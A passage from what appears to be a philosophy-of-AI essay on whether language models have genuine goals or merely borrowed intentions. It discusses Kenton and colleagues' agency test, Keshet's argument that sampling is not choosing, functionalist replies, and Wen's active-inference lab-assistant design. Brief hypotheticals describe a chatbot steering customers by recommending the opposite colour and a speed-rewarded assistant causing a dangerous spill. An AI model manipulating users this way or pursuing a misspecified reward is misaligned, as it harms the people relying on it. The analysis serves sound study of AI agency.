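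Kenton and colleagues' test shows the difference. If customers began to do the opposite of what the chatbot recommended, its recommendations of blue would make blue less common, and the next predictor would recommend it less. An agent that wanted more blue paint would recommend red instead. Reinforcement learning could produce that response if developers rewarded sales of blue paint, because it reinforces actions based on their later effects. Ordinary next-word training doesn't, so finding that outcome-trained models are agents would not confirm the prediction about pure predictors. A predictor might still acquire such an aim by accident, or because developers keep choosing the versions that influence people most.

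### Borrowed intentions

Even behavior that passes all these tests might not express a model's own intentions. According to Andreas, a person usually forms an intention and then chooses words to carry it out, but when a program samples text from a base model, the words can come first. If the first few happen to be "The best evidence that rutabagas are", the network has to continue as if a writer with a view about rutabagas had chosen them.

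Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, makes a general argument of this kind. He argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to an action and recognize the action as its own, and that this requires intrinsic intentionality, meaning thoughts that are about something for the thinker. A thermometer that shows 22°C has only derived intentionality, because the reading is about the temperature only to the people who use it. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but has not made a mistake. Keshet puts language models in the same category. A model calculates probabilities and a program draws from them at random, which he argues is no more a choice than a die roll is.

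He extends the argument to models that reason step by step. Such a model may write out several solutions and pick the most common one, but he argues that it selects by frequency or score and doesn't endorse a reason. He adds that a model may write that people ought to keep promises and later justify breaking one, without treating either statement as binding.

Part of the case depends on how the model learned. Keshet describes training as predicting the next token of human text, with sampling only afterwards. That is true of pretraining, but in reinforcement learning the model samples its own actions during training, and their results change its parameters. Training on outcomes can therefore make a model's early words more probable because of what they lead to, which is closer to choosing words for a purpose than Andreas's rutabaga example is. Keshet can reply that adjusting probabilities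 according to results still doesn't make the results matter to the model.

The randomness seems incidental to Keshet's objection, which would be just as strong if a program always picked the most probable token instead of sampling. He needs to show that nothing in the network plays the role of a commitment. Functionalists, who define mental states by their causal roles, would look for states that persist through a task, rule out conflicting actions and lead to corrections after a failure. Keshet answers that matching inputs and outputs doesn't prove that the states mean anything to the system. But functionalism is also about the organization that connects inputs to outputs, so his remaining reply is that this organization isn't enough without intrinsic meaning. Functionalists deny that, so the disagreement is about whether mental states require anything beyond causal organization.

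Keshet gives Dennett a similar answer, that a useful way to predict a system doesn't establish what the system is. This is a fair objection to inferring moral responsibility from the intentional stance, but it matters less for predicting or controlling a model. A wolf can hunt a deer without being morally responsible, and a model could likewise pursue an outcome without being able to make a promise. Keshet's conclusion is about responsibility, so it leaves room for goals in the weaker sense that Kenton and colleagues test.

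Wen is similarly skeptical, arguing from active inference. He holds that a system has real agency only if it can form and revise its own objectives, whereas a system trained by reinforcement learning pursues objectives that engineers supply. His example is a laboratory assistant that has to complete an enzyme test efficiently. If the sample turns unexpectedly acidic, a reward for speed could lead the assistant to add a strong base too quickly and cause a dangerous splash. Engineers could penalize spills, but they would have to anticipate every other hazard too. Wen proposes using a language model as the world model of an active inference agent that prefers to avoid spills and keep the enzymes intact. Such an agent would measure the acidity before slowly adding the base.

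Somebody would still have to specify those preferences for the agent, which Torresan and colleagues found is much like designing rewards. The more plausible advantage of Wen's design is that it evaluates an action's consequences when the situation arises, so it might avoid a hazard that never occurred in training. A reinforcement learner that plans could do this too if its reward covered the hazard.

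A goal also isn't borrowed just because it came from outside. On Kulveit's account, evolution fixed people's expectations of warmth and food, yet we still say that a hungry person wants to eat. If a trained goal is different, the difference must be in how it functions in the network, including whether it persists when prompts change, guides new plans, and remains when the actions that used to serve it stop working.
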